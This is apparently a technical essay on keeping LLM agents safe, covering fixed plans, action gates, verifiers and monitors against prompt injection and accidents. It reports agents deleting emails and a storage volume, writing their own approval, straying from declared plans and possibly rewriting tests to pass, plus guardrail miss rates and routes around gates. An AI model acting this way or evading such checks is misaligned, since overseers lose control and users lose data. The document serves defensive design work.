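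The second model also takes time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that it can take more than 10 seconds to process ten emails. In internal tests, reusing known plans and replacing the model with ordinary code for well-structured data cut token use and delay by up to half.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. CaMeL blocked 99.3 per cent of attacks, but its utility, or how much legitimate work it completed, was only 31.0 per cent. The competing system blocked 94.3 per cent of attacks with a utility of 95.1 per cent. CaMeL's utility score may depend heavily on how well the tools were documented for the test, so the 31 per cent figure may not hold elsewhere. Developers should still measure how well CaMeL completes ordinary tasks before adopting it.

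### The inbox task as a program

Yue had asked her agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. A planner could turn that request into a program like this one:

```
emails = list_emails("inbox")
suggestions = []
for e in emails:
    label = classify(e, ["keep", "archive", "delete"])
    suggestions.append((e.id, label))

approved = ask_user(suggestions)

for (id, label) in approved:
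    if label == "archive": archive(id)
    if label == "delete":  move_to_trash(id)
```

The function `classify` gives one email to a model without tools, which must return one of the three words. The function `ask_user` shows the suggestions on screen, waits for the user to answer, and returns only the ones the user ticked.

This design prevents two failures from the earlier experiments. The agent cannot forget the approval step, because that step is a line of code rather than a sentence in the context. It also cannot write its own approval, as one agent did in Wang and colleagues' simulated inbox, because approval comes only from the screen. A vague message such as "Keep going" has no effect. The agent cannot add a deletion either, because the program moves an email to the trash only if its ID is on the approved list.

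The program also removes the need for compaction, because each call to `classify` reads only one email. Emails in Wang and colleagues' mailbox averaged about 340 tokens. At one second per email, classifying all 460 one after another would take nearly eight minutes, though several calls could run at once.

The planner could still misread the request and archive emails before asking, or leave out the approval step. Code can catch some of these mistakes before the program runs, but only if someone has thought to write a rule for them, such as one that rejects any plan in which `move_to_trash` receives an ID that did not come from `ask_user`.

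The model can also misjudge an individual email. If it labels a tax receipt "delete" and the user approves 300 suggestions without reading them, the program will follow its plan and move the receipt to the trash. A hostile email could also influence its own label, but not the labels of other emails or the steps of the program.

Some inbox requests do not fit the design. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. Nobody can write the steps before reading the email, and an agent that reads it to get the steps must take instructions from outside text.

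### Agents that do not follow their own plans

A plan in the prompt gives much weaker protection than a program. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "only *advisory*". They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). In the standard plan's four phases, the agent was to read the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code and check the change.

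The models departed from the plan in different ways. The DeepSeek models often skipped phases or did them out of order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug anyway. Running an extra test is harmless and often sensible, but an agent that can add steps to its plan could also add one that deletes something.

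Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models and reduced violations, but a poor plan did more harm than no plan. A plan therefore helps with ordinary work even when nothing enforces it, so developers may trust it too much as a safeguard.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether agents follow plans that they wrote themselves. They had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary loop with the plan in the context. They counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out every step that the software could check, in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between.

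| Benchmark | Faithful runs, range across the three models |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12–25% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% |
| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 42–68% |

The abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, but the detailed results include figures as low as 12 per cent. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

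The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to decide whether an action matches a planned step. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the software's labels matched those of two human judges only modestly (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the judges agreed with each other about as poorly (0.35). The measure also leaves out added actions, which are the main danger in an inbox. An agent that completed every planned step in order but also deleted 50 emails would still count as faithful.

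### Plans checked against a schema

Code can reject an invalid plan before any tool runs. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this in August on two tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. It used two small, fairly old models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. Each model ran each task 100 times in each condition.

The first version of the harness enforced a fixed order for four stages, including loading the data and then validating it. It allowed one tool per stage, checked each output and limited retries. The second version also required the model to submit a plan as a list of stages and tools. If the list did not match the schema, the harness prompted the model again, up to two more times by default, and stopped the run if the list still did not match.

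Dhage measured reproducibility as the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common record exactly.

| Task and model | No harness | Fixed stages | Fixed stages and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Fixed stages alone clearly improved results in one case and clearly worsened them in two. With the checked plan, reproducibility reached 0.98 to 1.00. The abstract reports 1.000 for all four cases, but the results table gives 0.980 for loans with Qwen, where the model twice failed to call a tool.

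Much of this improvement comes from a change in what the harness recorded. The first version recorded the plan in the model's own words, so two runs counted as different if one said "load_document" and the other "Load Document". The second version recorded only the standard names of the stages and tools. Since the tasks allowed only one order of stages, every accepted plan produced the same entry. Tool order and outputs had already been nearly identical across successful runs, and 97 to 100 per cent of runs had succeeded without the plan check.

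The result is still useful for safety because the harness prevented unplanned tools from running in both versions, even where reproducibility fell to 0.38. A low reproducibility score therefore does not show that an agent is taking unpredictable actions. Its actions can also be wrong when the score is high.

The full harness used 15 to 17 per cent fewer tokens than no harness in every case. With it, Qwen finished 14 to 25 per cent faster, while Gemma took 41 to 47 per cent longer, perhaps because its plans failed the check more often. Both tasks were linear, with a correct order known in advance, so the models had no real planning to do. Dhage warns against extending the results to tasks that branch or require judgement.

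### Web agents that write the program first

Harder tasks are a better test of whether a complete plan is practical. Chow and colleagues built Baya, a web agent that writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses before contacting the live website. A separate process then runs the program, and if an error occurs, the model can revise the program up to three times.

Baya needs a list of operations with known effects, such as "search products" or "add to cart". Ordinary browser commands are unsuitable because their effects depend on the page. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at the same place on the screen might open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item. Chow and colleagues therefore built an interface by hand for each of four simulated websites, combining the site's own API with scripts for functions the API lacked.

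The evaluation compared Baya with two agents that used the ordinary loop, on 581 tasks with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. One of the loop agents had only a browser, while the other could also use the hand-built interface. A separate test with 84 prompt injection attacks used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
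|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with browser | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Loop with browser and interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |

Baya completed more tasks than the better-equipped loop agent, but at twice the cost and nearly four times the delay. The costs exclude building the interfaces. The attack figures count every case in which hidden text affected the agent's behaviour, but attackers achieved their full goal in at most 5.6 per cent of cases on any site with any model.

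Baya's advantage varied by site. On a discussion forum, it beat both loop agents by about 40 percentage points or more with every model. On a shop's administration site, the loop agent with the interface beat Baya with two of the three models, scoring 89.3 per cent to Baya's 78.7 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Reordering a product there takes a person one click but may take a program half a dozen operations.

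An earlier version of Baya wrote its plan as a structured list of operations instead of a program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed an average of 66.9 per cent of tasks across the four sites, compared with 82.4 per cent for the version that writes a program. The earlier version took only 82 seconds per task, and a person would probably find its plans easier to check. Developers may have to choose between a plan that people can review and one that can handle complicated work.

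Only 11 of the 627 programs called a model at run time, for jobs such as classifying subjective reviews. Piet and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by examining 860 WebArena tasks by hand. They judged that 81 per cent needed no model at run time, 19 per cent needed one only to process data, and none needed a new plan based on what the agent read. The task "Delete negative reviews", for example, needs a model only to decide which reviews are negative.

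These percentages depend on every website offering a complete, well-documented interface, but the forum's own interface supported only a third of its tasks. Chow and colleagues also left out tasks with vague instructions, though people often give agents requests like "clean up my inbox".

### When results do not fit the plan

The most common objection is that plans fail when an agent finds something unexpected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that plans go stale on long tasks, and that a revised plan can inherit errors from what the agent observed. If the model replans after reading every result, the design becomes the ordinary loop again. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this as a choice between a coherent plan made in advance and decisions based on what the agent sees.

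Small surprises can make a fixed program fail. Piet and colleagues describe a search for "COVID location tracker" that returns nothing because the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker". An agent in a loop would try a shorter search, but a fixed program does so only if its author planned for an empty result.

Oota and colleagues' results help show how much this rigidity hurts performance. Besides putting plans in the prompt, they tested executors in which code enforced the plan's structure. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

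| Benchmark | Loop without a plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |

Revising the plan after each step added about 8 points on ALFWorld and no more than about 2 elsewhere. On WebArena, the fixed and revised plans both did worse than the plain loop, the opposite of Baya's result. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of operating the websites, so their results don't show that a fixed plan generally helps or hurts task success.

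The paper's headline improvement, from 48 to 92 per cent on ALFWorld, came from a different method, in which the agent wrote several plans, carried out each one separately and kept the best outcome. This works in a game that can be restarted, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting emails.

Developers can allow some replanning without returning to the bare loop. Piet and colleagues suggest three responses when a program meets a problem it was not written to handle:

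- The program stops and reports the error to the user.
- The planner writes a new program from a fixed error code and the user's clarification, without seeing the content that the agent retrieved.
- The agent switches to an ordinary loop, but only after the user agrees, and with reduced permissions such as read-only access.

Baya uses a form of the second method. Its planner may receive notice that a search filter is invalid, but not the contents of a review or message. This protects against hostile text, but a revised plan can still be wrong, so it needs the same checks as the first. If a 500-step task requires three revisions and a reviewer checks each one, the reviewer checks four plans in total instead of 500 actions.

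A program that fails halfway has also made some of its changes already. If it stopped after 200 of 300 emails, running it again is harmless if it was moving them to the trash, but if it was sending them, the first 200 are sent twice. The replacement program therefore needs a record of completed actions, even if it isn't allowed to see the content of the emails.

### When the executor is also a model

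If a second model carries out the plan, it can misread a step or gradually stop following its instructions. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step requires. An executor adding up costs should have a calculator but no way to send email. The harness can also start each step with a fresh context, so the model has little of its earlier behaviour to copy.

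This limits the damage from drift but does not prevent wrong actions within a step. If the step is "delete the approved newsletters", the executor needs a deletion tool and could pass it the wrong email ID. It is safer for code to take the IDs directly from the approved list, as the inbox program does. Models are then needed only for judgements that code cannot make, such as whether an email is a newsletter.

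An executor that has to follow a plan's steps in order may still not finish them. When Oota and colleagues gave agents a fixed plan on ALFWorld, the agents completed every step within the action limit in only 54 to 73 per cent of tasks. An unfinished plan can be harmful if its last steps were meant to restore a backup or remove temporary access.

### Whether the protection extends to accidents

CaMeL and Baya are designed to resist attackers, while Yue's agent apparently went wrong with no attacker involved. Evidence about prompt injection applies to accidents only where the two cause harm in the same way.

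When one model both plans and acts, something in its growing context can change its next action. A hostile message, a lost rule or a bad example in its own history could each lead it to delete an email. An interpreter running a separate program deletes the email only if the program includes that step, whatever the model would have done. This part of the protection follows from the design and does not depend on how often attacks succeed in tests.

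In the PocketOS incident, a program written in advance for the original task would have had no step for finding another credential or deleting a storage volume, so it would have stopped at the failed login. Planning ahead might not have saved Grigorev's database, though. He let the agent run "terraform destroy" when it proposed the command, so he might well have approved the same step in a revised plan.

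The argument does not extend to mistakes in the plan itself. Researchers who study prompt injection treat the user's request as trustworthy and ask whether outside text can change what the agent does with it. But an accident can happen because the planner misunderstood the request or the user left something out. Even without an attack, Baya failed to complete about 22 per cent of its tasks. This figure does not distinguish programs that stopped harmlessly from programs that changed the wrong thing.

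A reviewer also cannot rely on a plan looking sensible. Oota and colleagues had a model grade plans for ALFWorld tasks and found almost no relationship between the grade and whether the agent succeeded (correlations of at most 0.18). Checking a plan for forbidden actions is easier, because a reviewer or a program can search for every step that deletes, pays or sends. That check can confirm that the inbox program asks before deleting anything, but not that it will pick the right emails.

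## Checking each action outside the model

A fixed plan prevents unplanned actions but makes an agent less able to adapt. Another design lets the model choose one step at a time but not carry out its choices directly. The model proposes each action, and an action gate, a check between the model and its tools, allows or refuses it. A gate works well for rules that someone can state exactly, such as "delete nothing without approval". It cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and it protects only the tools that developers route through it.

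### Propose, verify and commit

In the bare loop, the harness runs any tool call that has a valid form. With an action gate, each pass has three stages:

1. The model proposes an action, such as deleting a list of emails. Nothing in the mailbox changes yet.
2. A verifier compares the proposal with the rules and with the current state of the mailbox, account or database.
3. Separate code commits the action if the verifier accepts it. Otherwise, the code returns a reason, and the model can propose something else.

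Only the committing code holds the password or key for the outside service, so the model has no other way to act on it. The model still draws its action from the context, a_t ~ π(a | C_t), but the gate adds a condition:

commit a_t only if V(a_t, s_t) = 1

Here V is the verifier and s_t is the current state, including any recorded approvals. V does not depend on C_t, so compaction and drift cannot change its verdict on a given action. They only change how often the model proposes actions that V rejects.

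### A delete request without a recorded approval

Suppose the owner of an inbox wants to approve every deletion. The harness shows her the agent's suggestions, and when she ticks some of them, it stores their IDs in a table that the model cannot write to. Whenever the model calls the deletion tool, the gate runs a short check:

```
def check_delete(ids):
    for id in ids:
        if id not in approved:
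            return "refuse: no approval for " + id
    return "commit"
```

If she has approved emails 101 to 120, the gate gives these verdicts:

| The model proposes to | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete emails 101 to 120 | Commit |
| Delete emails 101 to 121 | Refuse, because she did not approve 121 |
| Delete emails 200 to 260, stating that she has agreed | Refuse, because the table holds no such approval |
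| Move emails 101 to 500 to a new folder | Commit, because the rule covers only deletion |

The gate gives the same result whether the model has kept, lost or misread the user's instruction. In Wang and colleagues' simulated inbox, the user never approved a deletion, so this gate would have refused every deletion in all 30 affected sessions, including those in which the agent had just reread the rule.

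As the last row of the table shows, the gate enforces the rule only as written, so it may allow something the owner wanted to prevent, such as moving 400 emails without asking.

### What happens after a refusal

A gate needs more than two outcomes when many agents work at once. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) describes a design for companies where agents may compute for hours while policies and records change. Agents can only submit proposals, and one service has the authority to commit them.

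| Outcome | Condition | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The information behind the proposal is current and the verifier passes it | The service records the action and sends it out |
| Reject as stale | A policy, fact or software component that the work relied on has changed | The agent loads the current version and redoes the work |
| Reject on verification | The verifier finds a fault | The agent reworks the proposal, or the service blocks or escalates it |
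| Duplicate | The service has already decided on this action | The service returns its earlier decision without acting again |
| Unavailable | The service cannot decide | The work waits |

The "duplicate" outcome prevents the common accident of paying twice. If the connection fails just after a payment, the agent receives no confirmation and may try to pay again. Each intended payment has a fixed ID, so the service recognises the second request and does not send the money again. The "unavailable" outcome stops actions when the gate is broken, instead of letting them through unchecked.

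When a proposal becomes stale, the system can keep other work that is still valid. Salas tested a supplier-approval process in which a tax rule changed partway through. The system discarded and repeated the tax check but kept the completed check of the supplier's legal identity. The demonstration used three runs with a small model, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how often.

### A bounded region with a fixed exit check

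Some tasks do not need a check on every action. Mandl and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that an agent should be free to vary within a bounded region, where its results are only drafts. A fixed check at the exit would then determine whether a result becomes authoritative, meaning that later steps may rely on it.

The exit check ignores differences that do not matter to those later steps. Let g(y) be the properties of a result y that the rest of the process uses. Two results y and y′ are process-equivalent if

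g(y) = g(y′)

The check accepts y if g(y) satisfies a set of conditions, C. People choose g and C before the run, and the agent cannot change either. Without this restriction, an agent could pass a failing test by rewriting the test.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid international bank account numbers. The seven exit conditions include passing the existing tests, using only approved libraries, changing files in only one folder and leaving the acceptance tests unchanged. One run meets all seven. Another produces working code but uses an unapproved library, so the check rejects it. A third produces different code from the first but has the same relevant properties, so the two runs are equivalent.

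The example also has no condition for account numbers in lower-case letters, so two runs could treat them differently and both pass. If g leaves out a property that matters, the exit check cannot detect when runs differ in that property. Mandl and colleagues offer no general method for choosing g.

For an inbox agent, g could be the exact list of emails to delete. Differences in the order it read them or how it worded its searches would not count. This separates harmless differences from dangerous ones, which Yagubyan's consistency scores could not do.

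### Where to put the boundary

The check has to run before any action whose effects other people or programs will rely on, or that nobody can reverse. An inbox agent can search and label drafts without a check, but it needs one before it trashes anything. Checking after every model call would add delay for no benefit, and waiting until the end of the session would be too late.

Mandl and colleagues base the choice on how easily someone can check the result and reverse the effect:

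| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | A wide region with automatic acceptance | Acceptance with spot checks or later review |
| **Irreversible** | A narrow region with a strict check before the effect | Approval by a person, or no language model at run time |

Coding products check an agent's work at different points. Claude Code checks individual actions. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch, a copy of the code that it can change without affecting the main version. It cannot merge its own changes, so review of the finished work is an important check. This gives the agent more freedom, but it depends on people being able to discard the work before it takes effect. An email takes effect when it is sent, so it must be checked before then.

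The framework is a way to think about design, not a tested safeguard. Mandl and colleagues ran no experiments, and nobody has yet measured how different boundaries affect the number of harmful actions.

### Permissions and rules in code

The simplest verifiers are lists. Permissions list the tools an agent may use, and allow-lists give the acceptable values, such as the folders it may change or the people it may email. People can read and test these lists easily, and the same proposed action always gets the same result.

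Lists cannot express rules that depend on amounts, time or earlier actions. For these, developers can write a condition in a formal language, meaning one with a single exact interpretation. A daily refund limit of $100 per customer, for example, becomes

refunds_today(customer) + amount ≤ 100

The verifier takes the total already refunded from the payment records and the amount of the new refund from the proposed action. The agent therefore cannot exceed the refund limit, even if three earlier refunds are no longer in its context.

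Checks of this kind help most when an agent proposes many invalid actions. *SAGE* (2026) tests planners for household robots with a verifier that rejects or repairs impossible steps, such as picking up an object the robot has not found. The verifier raised the share of successful steps by about 11 percentage points for a planner that had no other safeguards. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for planners that already had more structure. In a separate benchmark, the verifier made plans more valid but no more likely to be aimed at the right goal.

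Rules in code can also work better than the same rules in a prompt. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a household planner that revises its plan using a logic program's explanations of what is unsafe. None of its final plans contained a hazardous action, and it met every goal condition in 77.3 per cent of tasks. Giving a planner the rules without the full checking loop improved its performance but did not guarantee safety.

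Fixed checks can also correct errors without adding to the cost of running the model. *VReAct* (2026) attributes eight of the nine corrections in its 47-run pilot to such checks. The agent with verification and no planner answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two, while the agents without verification ran until they hit a limit and answered none. Ten questions are too few to estimate accuracy, but the results show that verification can help an agent stop before it hits a limit.

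### VerAct's zero violations

Nguyen's *VerAct* reports the largest test of symbolic checking covered here. A language model proposes actions, and a separate symbolic verifier checks them using exact rules rather than a language model. Across 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded without breaking a constraint 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.4 per cent for a rival approach whose guardrails rely on generated code.

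Checking by language models reduced performance by 41 per cent. Nguyen attributes 62.9 per cent of the problems to confusion about time and 33.5 per cent to arithmetic errors. The example constraints are medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come before others, and ordinary code can check all of them exactly. For instance, a program can decide whether a patient may have another dose by adding the doses from the past 24 hours and comparing the total with the limit.

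The abstract does not state how fully the rules were known in advance, which affects how much the finding of zero violations means. If the verifier enforced the same complete rules that the researchers used for scoring, a correct program would produce zero violations by design. The success rate would then be more informative, because it shows that the verifier did not achieve safety by refusing everything. By the rule for clean test runs, 28,080 independent episodes without a violation put the violation rate below about 0.01 per cent. That bound applies only to those constraints and similar tasks, and it does not cover harm that the constraints did not describe.

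### Language models as verifiers

Some rules need judgement that exact code cannot supply. A program can check whether an email goes to an approved address, but it cannot easily tell whether the message reveals a client's plans. A second language model can read the message and apply a rule written in ordinary words, but its answer can be wrong or vary between runs. Mandl and colleagues point out that an exit check made by a model is probabilistic, and they leave open when such a check can be reliable enough.

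Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, found that existing guardrail models detected an average of only 58.57 per cent of attacks in one benchmark. Even when a guardrail noticed a problem, blocking the plan usually lost the legitimate part of the user's task. They therefore trained a verifier that can allow a plan, block it, or return an "update" verdict, which sends a partly unsafe plan back for revision. Across their tests, average task success rose from 28 per cent without a guardrail to 69 per cent with this verifier, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74 to 10 per cent. Because one attack in ten still succeeded, the verifier cannot be the only protection for an irreversible action.

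A verifier may also share the agent's errors. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden action once in 100 steps, and its verifier misses 10 per cent of forbidden actions. If the misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, one forbidden action gets through per 1,000 steps. But a verifier built on the same model may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent. If it misses 60 per cent of the forbidden actions this agent proposes, six get through per 1,000 steps. Testers should measure a verifier on mistakes its own agent has made, because its score on a general set of bad actions may overstate how many of those mistakes it catches.

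Developers can limit the model's part in the decision. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model extracts small facts from an agent's actions, and a logic solver decides whether those facts break a rule. For a rule that legal staff must approve any email quoting a price, the model would judge only whether the email quotes a price, and code would look up the approval. Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, this approach improved results by an average of 16.6 per cent over language models that judged the whole case. The solver removes errors of logic, but the model can still misread an action. If it overlooks the price in an email, it gives the solver a false fact.

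### Predicting danger before it arrives

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss harm that results from a combination of safe actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a package. Each action is safe on its own, but it is dangerous for the robot to stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

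ProbGuard estimates the chance that a run will remain safe. Experts first choose a few relevant facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. The software then counts how often earlier runs moved from one state to another. If n_i is the number of recorded moves out of state i, and n_ij is the number that led to state j, the basic estimate is

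P(j | i) = n_ij / n_i

The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate P_safe, the chance that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, and intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ. It can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and Wei tested both interventions on household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
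| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Halting at the strict threshold removed nearly all unsafe behaviour but also stopped most useful work. The warning did better than halting at θ = 0.5 on both measures, perhaps because the agent could change course and continue. However, a warning is only text in the prompt, which the agent can ignore, so it makes unsafe attempts less likely but does not block them.

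The same method gave early warnings in a driving simulator, although the driving software was not a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

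ProbGuard learned each model from 30 runs, while the formal guarantee that Wang and Wei discuss would require at least 185. ProbGuard also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. Unless the developer has included the loss of an instruction among those facts, an agent that has just lost one through compaction gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that still has it.

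### Successful runs with invalid steps

A successful result can hide many failed actions. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prefix Executability* by checking whether every tool call in a run was executable, meaning that the tool existed, the arguments were valid, the necessary conditions held and any data the call referred to was available.

The table compares an agent that followed an unchecked plan with one whose plan a language model had checked before execution. The results are for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks.

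| Benchmark and plan | Tasks completed | Runs in which every call was executable |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, unchecked | 94% | 47% |
| BFCL, checked | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox, unchecked | 69% | 48% |
| ToolSandbox, checked | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, a developer who counted only completed tasks would see no benefit from the check. With the older Llama-4 Maverick and an unchecked plan, 148 of the 200 runs succeeded, but in 138 of those the model made at least one invalid call before succeeding.

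Whether a call can execute does not determine whether it is safe. Tools often reject invalid calls, and an executable call can delete the wrong email. The measure still matters because an agent that reaches its goal by trial and error makes more attempts, and in a live system a wrong one may succeed.

The benefit did not consistently extend to simulated airline and retail customer service. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the share of fully executable runs changed by 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0), while the process used about 40,700 more tokens and took 177 seconds longer. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the plans became outdated as customers replied and records changed. A gate that checks each action against current records could avoid this problem, but they did not test one.

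### Checks at the commit point

A gate that checks each action can still rely on outdated information if the state changes between the check and the commit. Refusing every action whose underlying state has changed would also block safe actions, because many changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing to publish a dataset that has passed validation. An audit program may update a counter in the record, or a new validation may fail. Either event changes the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes publication unsafe.

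In September, Zheng and colleagues compared several guards on 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. During the tests, another program deliberately changed the data just before each action took effect.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Conditions checked, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% |
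| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if this record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Refuse if the action's conditions no longer hold | 0% | 0% |

The separate check worked no better than having no check because the change arrived just after it. The last three guards tested their condition as part of the write, so nothing could change between the test and the write. They took a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

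The percentages depend on the mix of changes in the test. When changes arrived at random times, checking first and writing separately led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts. Under the heaviest load, the guard that checked the record's version refused safe work in 4.8 to 45.5 per cent of attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless. A gate on an inbox could also refuse safe work. If the owner has approved deleting 20 old newsletters, a new email changes the mailbox but not those messages, so a gate that refused after any change might never delete anything from a busy inbox.

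Checking only the action's conditions is more precise, but it relies on someone having listed them all. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside the written conditions, including deleting a file that another job had started to use and granting access after an approval had expired, and the check missed all five. A version check, which is cruder, stopped three of them because the record itself had changed. For irreversible actions, a version check may therefore be worth using even though it refuses some actions unnecessarily.

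The gate also needs a reliable source of information. When Zheng and colleagues took the expected version number from the model's proposal, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9 per cent of decisions. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read. When the harness recorded the version itself, no unsafe writes occurred under the listed conditions. Approvals also need a source other than the model, so the inbox gate reads its own table and ignores the model's account of what the user said.

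Explaining why an action was blocked can stop an agent from retrying it. After an unsafe change, the small models in the test repeated the blocked action 48.2 per cent of the time when told only that the version had changed, and 1.6 per cent of the time when told which condition had failed and its current value. The gate blocked the retries in both cases, but fewer retries mean less wasted work and fewer chances to exploit a gap in the rules by accident.

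### Unwritten rules and unchecked routes

Developers can reduce the danger from unwritten rules by listing what an agent may do and blocking everything else. In the PocketOS incident, a list that allowed only the operations needed for the test environment would have blocked the deletion of the storage volume, even if nobody had anticipated that mistake. Such a list also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to include.

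Checking each action outside the model works poorly with general-purpose tools. An external check can inspect the arguments of a tool that only deletes emails, but a command line can run almost any program, and a command's effect may not be clear from its text. Developers can replace the command line with narrow tools for risky jobs. If the agent still needs a command line, they can run it in a sandbox that holds no credentials for live systems and make a separate, checked tool the only route to those systems.

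Every route to the outside service has to pass through the gate. In a local test by Salas, 18 approved commands produced 18 outside effects when the gate controlled all access. When programs also had direct credentials, eight more effects occurred without approval. A comparison with the outside service's log found all eight, but only after they had happened.

Rules for single actions also need to account for totals and the order of actions. An agent may be allowed to send a supplier one customer record but not the whole customer list. If the rule covers only the current message, the agent could send the whole list one record at a time. The gate therefore needs to keep a running count outside the model and enforce a limit for the whole session or day. With several agents, it has to count their actions together. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that verifying each agent separately is not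 enough when agents communicate and delegate work to each other.

### How false refusals add up

A strict gate can make long tasks impractical. If it wrongly refuses 1 per cent of safe actions, and the errors are independent, a 100-step task has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of finishing without a false refusal. Zheng and colleagues cite a replay of recorded agent runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged about 70 per cent of successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

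Some false refusals do little harm, because the agent can choose another action or ask the user. Others leave a task half finished, as when the gate allows the agent to cancel a booking but refuses to let it make the replacement. Developers can avoid this by having the gate check both steps before allowing the first. They should also record refusals and have someone review them, since users who keep running into pointless refusals are likely to switch the gate off.
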